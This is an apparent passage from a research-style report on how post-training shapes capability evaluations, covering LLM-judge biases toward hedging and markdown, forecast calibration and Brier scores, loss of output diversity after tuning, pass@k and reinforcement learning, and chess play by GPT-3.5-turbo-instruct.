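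The penalty for hedging may partly be a reasonable response to weaker claims rather than a bias against a style. In one sample passage, a method that varies a paper's style "while preserving" its content became one that does so "while seeking to preserve" it, which a careful human reviewer might fairly read as a weaker claim. An automatic test of factual consistency gave the hesitant versions 0.895, the lowest score of the four kinds of rewrite. That score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedges and boosters. A hedge in a research paper limits what the authors say they have shown, but "I'm not sure, but" in front of the right name doesn't change the answer that a grader checks against an answer key.

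### Formatting and register

Formatting is easier to separate from content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other in plain prose. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the markdown minus the share in which it preferred the prose, so an indifferent judge would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at 0.10. The order of the two answers made almost no difference.

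Markdown might simply be easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With only 60 human judgments, the margin of error is roughly 13 points either way. The evidence that these judges favor markdown more than people do is therefore convincing for those near the top of the range and much weaker for the one at 73%.

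Formatting has little effect on judges when one answer is wrong. Yin and colleagues also put professional formatting on wrong answers to mathematics problems and left the right answers plain, and their three judges still chose the right answer in 91% to 98% of cases. Together with the EMBER contest, this suggests that style acts mostly as a tiebreaker. The risk of distortion is greatest when an evaluator compares two models with similar ability but different writing styles on tasks without a clear answer.

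Preferences about length differ more from judge to judge. Soumik tested padded answers, which were longer but no more informative. Llama and the two Gemini models favored them, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude leaned slightly toward the shorter version. All five usually recognized when the longer answer was more complete. Changing only the judge could therefore change which of two models wins.

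*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, March 2026) gives the clearest comparison of how style affects grades in different subjects. The researchers wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one in non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize style. The table shows how many points the essays lost.

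| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 combinations of model and alteration produced a significant change, a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen graded non-native phrasing in mathematics. The contrast fits the idea that style matters when content doesn't settle the grade, but two features of the design may exaggerate it. Both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, so smaller effects would have been hard to see. Also, many teachers would consider register when grading an essay, and no human graded the altered essays, so it's unclear how much of the loss people would have agreed with.

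Assistants rarely write in slang, so this penalty seldom lowers their scores. It could still affect comparisons, because a judge that marks down informal prose favors any model whose post-training led it to write formally.

### What caution costs in a forecast

A forecaster who thinks an event is 90% likely but reports 70% is hedging with a number. The usual measure of forecasts for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o:

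Brier score = (f − o)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the true probability of the event is p, the expected score is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no forecaster can avoid it. The other term is a penalty for reporting something different from p, and it is smallest when f equals p, so the rule rewards honest reporting. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper.

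If an event has a probability of 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Hedging to 0.7 worsens the score to 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13, and the extra 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 by which the forecaster understated the probability. Accuracy, which counts any forecast above 50% as a "yes," is 90% in both cases. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy would miss the hedge, and one who looks only at the Brier score might mistake it for ignorance. Small hedges add little to the score because the penalty grows with the square of the error, so understating a probability by 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025.

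*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that seemed to hedge in this way. The system, built around GPT-4, searched for news and then estimated probabilities for questions from five forecasting platforms. On 914 test questions, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the platforms' human users. During development, the system beat the crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure but lost where the crowd was nearly certain, apparently because it rarely gave low probabilities. It also improved more slowly than the crowd as the answer to a question became clearer.

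The researchers suspected that safety training had taught the model to moderate its predictions. They note in support that on questions where the crowd was within 5 points of certainty, the model's accuracy was 7% higher and its Brier score 0.04 worse. Hedging would produce this pattern, but they don't say what either figure is compared with. If it is the crowd, the crowd was wrong on roughly 7% or more of the questions it was nearly sure of, which would be surprising for a crowd they describe as well calibrated.

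Other explanations are possible. The system averaged six forecasts, which tends to pull extreme numbers toward the middle. Its reasoning may also have left it less sure than the crowd. For example, a system that overlooks how close a deadline is will give a moderate number because it reasoned badly, and that number will accurately reflect what it concluded.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, helps distinguish hedging from real uncertainty. If events forecast at 70% happen 90% of the time, the forecaster is hedging. If they happen 70% of the time, the forecaster knows less than someone who can sort those events into more and less likely ones. Halawi and colleagues' system was well calibrated overall, and most of the remaining error was underconfidence near 0 and 1. Standard recalibration methods, which would have moved the forecasts closer to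 0 and 1 if they were consistently underconfident, did not improve its performance. The system therefore probably hedged only slightly, and weaker information or reasoning better explains most of its gap to the crowd. The researchers did not test the role of safety training, which would require a comparison with a base model, whose probabilities are often better calibrated.

Like hedging toward the middle, a habit of calling most events unlikely can distort a forecasting score. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to do this. Most events in many forecasting datasets don't happen, so a model with this habit can score well without any skill at distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't.

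### What forecasting models represent but do not state

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) supports the idea that a model's stated number can be a poor guide to what the model represents internally, though the error in this case was mostly overconfidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast world events. The model names an outcome and states how likely it is to be right. Its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but it was right about 37% of the time. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence only 44%. By the formula above, these last two gaps add about 0.05 and 0.10 to the expected Brier score, each more than the 20-point hedge added in the earlier example.

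The team then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether each answer would be right. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.044 for the best-calibrated probe and 0.093 for the model's own stated confidence. The difference was larger in two general-purpose models whose weights the team left unchanged: 0.054 against 0.287 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 against 0.255 for GLM-4.5-Air.

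This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the title suggests. The probes were trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and that training supplied some of the calibration. For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.756 against 0.758, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The stated confidence already contained that information, but on a distorted scale. The two GLM models give better support, since their probes ranked answers more accurately than the stated confidence did. For GLM-4.7-Flash, though, that advantage was no longer statistically clear after the team removed cases in which the written reasoning revealed the answer.

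*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) likewise found that models encode a calibration signal separately from the confidence they state. If the two are separate, post-training could make a model sound more or less sure without changing what it knows, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a tuned model's forecasts are underconfident.

### Remedies and overcorrection

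The simplest remedy, telling the grader to mark content only, works unevenly. Jadhav and colleagues' judges penalized informal essays despite two explicit instructions not to. In Soumik's tests, a general rubric with separate marks for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning changed the judges' agreement with human preferences by about 2 points at most. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict did more to reduce the preference for markdown, which fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but remained strong.

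Yin and colleagues had more success with warnings about a particular bias. A warning about assertive language raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 from about 93% to 96%, and one about citations raised Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Warnings about formatting slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges, but asking them to criticize their own verdicts slightly raised it. Such instructions seem to help most when the evaluator already knows what the judge gets wrong.

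A content rubric that lists the specific facts or steps an answer must contain should work better than general criteria, because it replaces one overall impression with a series of checks. The closest test of this is EMBER's set of questions with reference answers. Hedges had almost no effect on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4-turbo there, but GPT-4o failed about a fifth of the correct answers it had passed without them. A checklist reduces the effect of style but doesn't eliminate it, so the evaluator still has to test the particular judge.

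Another option is to rewrite every answer in one neutral style before grading. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this approach on decisions about consumer complaints rather than grading. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three systems, including those two, then decided what remedy the customer should get. Complaints in better-educated and higher-status styles got slightly more generous decisions. In a trial with 500 complaints, converting all 36 versions to plain, polite prose before the decision reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%. The model remained about as sensitive as before to changes in the facts.

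The same treatment reversed two of the gaps in the third system, which returns probabilities instead of text. It also did not make individual decisions more stable. Before the treatment, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system, and rewording still caused disagreements afterward. Rewriting can also change the facts. Two outside models that audited the study's rewrites found material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. In a capability test, a capable rewriter might correct a wrong answer or damage a right one, and the score would then partly measure the rewriter.

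Hedges are a particular problem for neutral rewriting. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of who contributed the ideas in peer reviews, used a prompt that removes signs of authorship while keeping the content. The prompt's rules include "NO modal hedges" (words such as "may" and "might"). That rule suits a study of authorship, but in a capability test it would turn "this step may need a catalyst" into "this step needs a catalyst," and a tentative answer would get the same credit as a confident one.

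The third remedy leaves the answers alone and adjusts the results statistically. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, uses a method called style control. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models that borrows the design, describes its two features as length and markdown formatting. In simplified form, the method fits

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + b × (style of A − style of B)

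The coefficient b is estimated from all the votes together and measures how much a difference in style alone changes the log-odds of a win. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a log-odds of about 0.41. If A's longer answers account for all of that 0.41, the two models' adjusted strengths are equal, and the method predicts a 50% win rate between answers of the same length. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models trained on human preferences, found that length had more influence than markdown and that controlling for both worked better than controlling for either alone. Neither feature measures hedging, so adjusting for a cautious model's style would require another term, such as the number of hedges per 1,000 words.

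Regression can overcorrect because style and substance are correlated. If abler models tend to write longer answers because they include more content, the regression may attribute part of their ability to length and then subtract it. *RM-Bench* instead provides short, detailed and formatted versions of both the right and the wrong answers, so that an evaluator can compare content at a fixed style. This gives firmer evidence than regression, but someone has to write the versions and check that those of each answer have the same content.

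A deeper objection to all three remedies is that knowing how sure to be, and saying so clearly, is part of being good at a task. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and says when she is unsure is more useful than one who is right just as often but always sounds certain. On this view, an evaluator who strips out hedges before grading discards part of what the test should measure.

The strength of the objection depends on whether a model's hedges help predict whether its answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), a study of errors in language models, found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A judge with no answer key therefore has some reason to trust a hedged answer less. But the signal is weak. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and the degree of hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than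 chance (0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). A large deduction for hedging is hard to justify on those figures, and a judge with the correct answer doesn't need the hedge as a clue.

Some penalties also go beyond anything people would consider fair. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) asked three computer science graduates to rate 250 pairs of answers for each of four kinds of added cue, including appeals to authority and to majority opinion. The LLM judge's ratings had dropped by 0.57 to 1.56 points, depending on the cue, and the human ratings showed no difference in quality that could explain it. Hedges were not among the cues, so this doesn't settle whether the penalty for doubt is excessive. (People have biases about style as well, such as expert readers' dislike of prose that sounds AI-written.)

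The right correction therefore depends on what the score is for. If it measures a model's knowledge of a fact or procedure, a correct answer deserves full credit even if it is hedged. Calibration and clarity should count when the score measures how far users can rely on the model. For forecasts, an evaluator can cover both purposes by reporting two Brier scores, one for the model's raw probabilities and one for the same probabilities after a simple adjustment that makes them more or less extreme. The adjustment is fitted on separate questions. The difference between the scores estimates how much the model lost by overstating or understating its confidence. The adjustment has to be simple, because one with many parameters could add information about the questions that the model lacked.

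## Convergence on a single way of answering

Post-training also makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. This can lower its score on any task that rewards originality, unpredictability or many different attempts, even if each answer is good on its own.

### How a slight preference becomes a fixed habit

Preference tuning typically maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

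tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

The number β sets how strongly training favors higher reward. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to propose either of two designs, and the reward model scores the first slightly higher, by 0.1. With β at 10, training makes the first design 2.7 times as likely as the second. With β at 50, it becomes 148 times as likely, and the second design appears less than 1% of the time.

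Disagreement among the people who supply the preferences does little to prevent convergence. In one of Dierking and colleagues' experiments, 75% of the preference labels favored one side of a disagreement over values. The reward models learned to score the majority side higher on nearly every question, and under the strongest tuning the models took that side on 93% of new questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. Only a near-even split of 55 to 45 made much difference, lowering the rate to 70%.

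Converging on one way of answering usually helps on tasks with one right answer, because a model that always gives its best answer outscores one whose answers vary. It hurts when an evaluator wants a range of ideas. A model asked for a design twenty times may describe the same design in different words each time. Red-teamers reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly kept returning to one design.

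### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks where a predictable model does badly. They compared the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct, and three came from the Tülu 3 project. Of the Tülu versions, one had instruction tuning only, one added direct preference optimization, and one used the full recipe, including reinforcement learning.

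The simplest task was to name a random whole number from 0 to 10, and West and Potts collected 1,500 answers from each model. The tuned models chose 7 far too often, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The base models also leaned slightly toward 7, so post-training probably amplified an existing bias.

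When asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models spread their choices more evenly, and some of the larger ones beat the base model on the same measure. But they did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet this was the most common result for every tuned model. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a random generator does.

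In the games, the model played against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the best reply to the most likely one. In rock-paper-scissors, only a player who chooses evenly among the three moves is safe from this program. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

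| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, instruction tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, with preference optimization | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
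| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models fell well short of ideal play but did best in every column. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, and in some rounds the larger Llama-Instruct was almost certain to play a particular move.

The evidence on creative writing is much thinner. West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model on four everyday topics. People judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. Their overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who supply preference data have similar tastes, preference tuning will favor pleasant poems over original ones. The study covered only four topics,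 so the result is suggestive at best.

Models that scored higher on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of common benchmarks, tended to do worse on the number tasks and games. West and Potts suggest there may be a basic trade-off between the two sets of skills. But all ten models came from one family, so the pattern may reflect only the difference between base and tuned versions. The tasks also measure how a model behaves without tools. An agent with a command line could call a random number generator, so a low score on these tasks would understate what it can do.

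### The chat template as a trigger

Some of the lost variety returns when the evaluator changes only the layout of the prompt. Assistants normally receive a user's message inside a chat template, a fixed arrangement of markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without this template. The nine tasks included answering everyday questions, finishing stories, and inventing news items or book titles.

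For most tasks, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and measured the average distance between their meanings, using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. For the rest, they measured how evenly 1,024 responses were spread over topics, places or titles. The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, the variety score for Llama 3 8B Instruct doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

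Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" still reduced it, and it recovered fully only when the model was given the instruction alone. With the template, the model's choice of words was also more predictable from the start of an answer. This fits the idea that the template triggers a way of answering learned in post-training, much as a data-extraction layout made Tülu 3 answer too briefly.

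The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the template can't have erased the missing variety. But these measures rise with any difference between answers, including rambling or irrelevant text, so they don't show that the extra variety would raise a capability score. Dropping the template can also hurt performance. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one model with several prompt formats, it did best on mathematics and instruction-following when the test format matched the training format, but the match made little difference on knowledge tests.

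### Training in a default viewpoint and recovering the alternative

A narrow default does little harm if the model still answers differently when asked. To test whether it does, Dierking and colleagues trained a default viewpoint into models and measured what else changed. They call the concentration of ordinary answers on one viewpoint "default collapse", and they separately measured whether the model can adopt another viewpoint when instructed.

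Their main dataset has 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each offers two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values. For example, one question asks whether to plan a trip in detail (avoiding uncertainty) or leave the itinerary open (accepting it). The team trained twelve copies each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, one for each end of each value. They kept about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

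The team gave each copy three tests. First, they used a neutral prompt to see which side the copy took by default. To measure steerability, they told the copy to follow each side in turn, and counted a question only if the copy complied both times. To test recognition, they described one side and asked the copy which answer expressed it, and counted a question only if the copy was right for both sides. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 on the test questions.

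| Stage | Took the trained side by default | Followed both sides when told to | Recognized both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

(The first 50% is automatic, because the average covers copies headed in opposite directions.)

The one-sided training in the table used ordinary instruction tuning. Preference tuning had similar effects, which were worse when the tuning was stronger. With direct preference optimization, GPT-4.1 mini's steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest. In most cases where the model failed to follow an instruction, it also failed to recognize the matching answer.

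That pattern led to the recovery experiment. The team took the twelve Llama copies that had become almost impossible to steer and trained them only on recognition questions, with no instructions to adopt a viewpoint. Steerability rose above 90% after a few updates, and it recovered almost as well on the work and family questions, which neither round of training had covered. The trained default stayed at 92% or more in ten of the twelve copies but fell to 74% in one and 35% in another.

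The first round of training seems to have suppressed the model's grasp of the other side rather than erased it. If it had erased it, brief training in labeling answers shouldn't have let the model act on that side in unfamiliar topics. Free-text answers also support this. After one-sided training, the Llama copies chose the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction. But when the team removed the options and told them to take the other side in their own words, an LLM judge rated their answers 5.12 on average, down from 6.28 before training, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. Much of the ability remained even though the multiple-choice score was close to zero, so the open-ended test was the better guide here.

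The recovery does not prove that nothing was lost. The recognition and steering prompts were identical except for the task at the end, so practice at one could have directly improved the other. Retraining also raised both scores above their starting levels, so it did more than restore what was there. This problem was clearer with survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Steerability began at 46%, fell to 31% after one-sided training, and rose to 66% after recognition training. An evaluator who saw only the last two figures might infer 35 points of hidden ability, when the model had shown only 15 of them before the one-sided training. A useful control would be to train recognition on one value and test steerability on another.

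Another weakness is that the multiple-choice scores compare only the probabilities a model gives to the two answer letters, and seven of the twelve retrained copies gave those letters less than a fifth of their total probability. This probably doesn't explain the recovery, because steerability still averaged 95% in the five copies that gave the letters at least half. A larger limitation is that the result concerns viewpoints rather than skills. Arguing for a flexible itinerary takes no special expertise, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a tuned model retains a difficult technical ability that it doesn't show.

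### Adapting to examples

Commercial post-training is less one-sided than this experiment, but it also seems to make models slower to adapt. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks. A typical task shows a model several of one person's survey answers and asks it to predict the next. The model has to shift from its usual answer toward that person's, so general knowledge is not enough.

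The team compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and used the best. The tuned version did significantly worse in 35 of 76 accuracy comparisons and better in 7, two of which involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer. On eight tests of general ability with the same kind of prompt, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the tuned models could still use examples to bring out what they knew, but they had more trouble when the examples called for an unusual answer.

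The losses in accuracy could be small. After tuning, Gemma's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the probability it typically gave the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to about 2%. (These probabilities are geometric means, calculated from the published losses on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.) The tuned model left very little probability for answers other than its first choice, so repeated sampling would seldom produce them.

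Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning creates priors too strong for a few examples to overcome, or that it concentrates too heavily on tasks with one correct answer. They did not test either explanation. Models trained with their method adapted about as well as the base models, but the training started from base models, so the result doesn't show whether an already tuned model can regain its lost ability to adapt.

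### Scores for one attempt and for many

Convergence can reverse the ranking of two models, depending on how many attempts the evaluator allows. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a tuned model and a base model are given a test with two problems. The tuned model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 10% of the time.

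| Attempts | Tuned model (0.9 and 0) | Base model (0.3 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The tuned model's success rate on a single attempt is more than twice the base model's, but further attempts barely help it because it keeps failing the same problem. The base model overtakes it at the fourth attempt. After twenty attempts, the base model has a 99.9% chance of having solved the first problem and an 88% chance of having solved the second.

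In practice, evaluators don't know p. They generate n answers to each problem, count the c that are correct, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers would contain at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

The right number of attempts to measure depends on whether the user can tell a success from a failure. A programmer with a full set of tests can generate 100 programs and keep one that passes, so pass@100 describes what the model can deliver. Someone who needs medical advice and can't check it gets little from 100 answers if only one is right.

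### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on those they could already solve. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the starting models generally caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 821 mathematics problems that were not in its training set.

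| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes correct answers easier to find without adding new ways of reasoning, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. On a set of 30 competition problems, the trained model solved 19 at least once. The base model solved all of those and four more. Raising a model's sampling temperature makes its output more random. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the gap closed only partly.

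The evidence for narrowing is more mixed than that summary suggests. The researchers also tried six training algorithms, and models trained with three of them slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the 821 problems. On MATH500, an easier test, all six exceeded it, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These results are closer to a tie than a loss. The clearest decline came with longer training.

Some of the base model's correct answers could also be lucky guesses. The 30 problems came from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer within 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used. They therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. Their programming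 results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. But most of the programming comparisons started from models that were already tuned, so they isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, not of post-training as a whole.

Later work offers an explanation for the lost problems. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the correct answers that the model produces during training. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples eight answers, there is a 92% chance that all eight are wrong, leaving nothing to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses concentrate on these rarely solved problems, and that keeping the model close to its base version on them preserves the rare solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that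 standard training tends to stay within the base model's range, but argues that training with more outside structure can go beyond that range.

ProRL, a 2025 paper cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), disputes the conclusion more directly and argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what models can solve. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite trend over 450 steps but left open whether training on a larger scale could surpass the base model. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every number of attempts. Some post-training can therefore add ability, so an evaluator can't treat a base model as an upper limit without knowing how the developer trained the tuned version.

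In experiments from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the tie. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 4B's pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the base model scored 61.6% and the trained one 61.4%. The trained model had also converged on one way of starting, which complicates how to interpret the tie. It consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem," and 16 of its responses contained 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

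The researchers then made the base model begin its answers with "Alright" and write the rest itself. In a separate run with 16 attempts per problem, this raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its score to 4.5%. The benefit of "Wait" evidently depended on writing it at the right moment.

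In the most revealing test, the base model wrote the solution, and the trained model supplied a token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems. This was a statistically significant improvement over the trained model, but the improvement over the base model could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning had thus taught the trained model choices that were useful on more problems than its own pass@256 suggested, and its narrower range of answers hid some of their value. The combination uses more compute per attempt because it runs both models at every step, and its results do not prove that the trained model can reason in ways the base model never could. The models in both studies are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the results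 may differ for leading models that receive far more reinforcement learning.

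## Comparing a base model with its tuned version

A base model has had no post-training, so it should lack most of the refusals, caveats and fixed layouts that can hide a tuned model's ability. Testing the same model before and after post-training therefore seems like the natural way to separate style from ability. Such comparisons have shown that base models have an advantage in games and original poems, and that they tend to catch up with tuned models over hundreds of attempts.

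A base model and its tuned version need different prompts, which complicates the comparison. A base model continues documents, so if the prompt is a lone question, it may add more questions, as if writing a worksheet. It does better when the answer is the natural next thing in the document, as on a page of solved problems that ends with an unsolved one. A tuned model is trained to respond to requests, and it may comment on an unfinished document instead of continuing it.

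Suppose a base model and its tuned version get these scores on the same 100 tasks:

| | Prompt is a document to continue | Prompt is a request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 20 |
| Tuned model | 45 | 65 |

The tuned model leads by 45 points when the evaluator sends both models requests, but the base model leads by 15 when both get documents. When each model gets the format it handles better, the tuned model leads by 5. This last comparison is the fairest if the evaluator looked equally hard for a good format for each model.

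### Chess in 2023

The best-known example of a skill that seemed to vanish in chat models is chess. Many chess games are online in a standard notation called PGN, which lists the moves in order under a header naming the players. A language model can therefore play by continuing the list.

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton (2023) had earlier found that GPT-4 lost badly to a chess engine that looked only one move ahead, even when given long prompts and descriptions of the board. The new model played at around 1,800 Elo. It easily beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level rated 1,700 and lost respectably at the next level, rated 2,000.

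Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put ChatGPT at around 1,000 when correctly prompted, and a later note on the post put the instruct model at 1,800 to 2,000. A gap of 800 points implies an expected score of 0.99. These ratings came from informal tests, and opinion at the time varied widely. *Debunking the Chessboard*, which set out to settle the matter with hundreds of games, mentions claims ranging from a GPT that beats 99% of players to one that makes lots of illegal moves.

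In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave the model a PGN header for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, followed by the moves so far, and had it predict the next move. It never produced an illegal move over at least a few thousand moves, whereas GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without making several.

The model was predicting likely moves, which are not always good ones. When Carlini played a joke opening, bringing out White's king on the second move, the model brought out its own king, as human players often do in reply. Carlini also gave it puzzles in which the moves leading to the position were either those of the real game or a legal but absurd sequence. It did only half as well on the same positions when the moves were absurd. It may have predicted weak moves because the earlier ones looked like those of weak players, or it may have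 tracked the pieces less accurately after such an odd sequence. Either way, its score with the absurd moves understated how well it could solve the puzzles.

Slatton attributed the difference to the chat models' training on human feedback and called the new model a "pure completion model." But as Carlini points out, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was itself instruction-tuned. The gap was therefore between two kinds of tuned model, one that continues text and one that chats. The result shows that a model can still play well after some post-training, but it isn't a comparison of a base model with its tuned version.

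### What better prompts recovered in 2024

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight pitted 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than any of the others. *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum discussion of the results, lists four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

- Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the skill.
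- GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess games.
- Something about particular model architectures matters.
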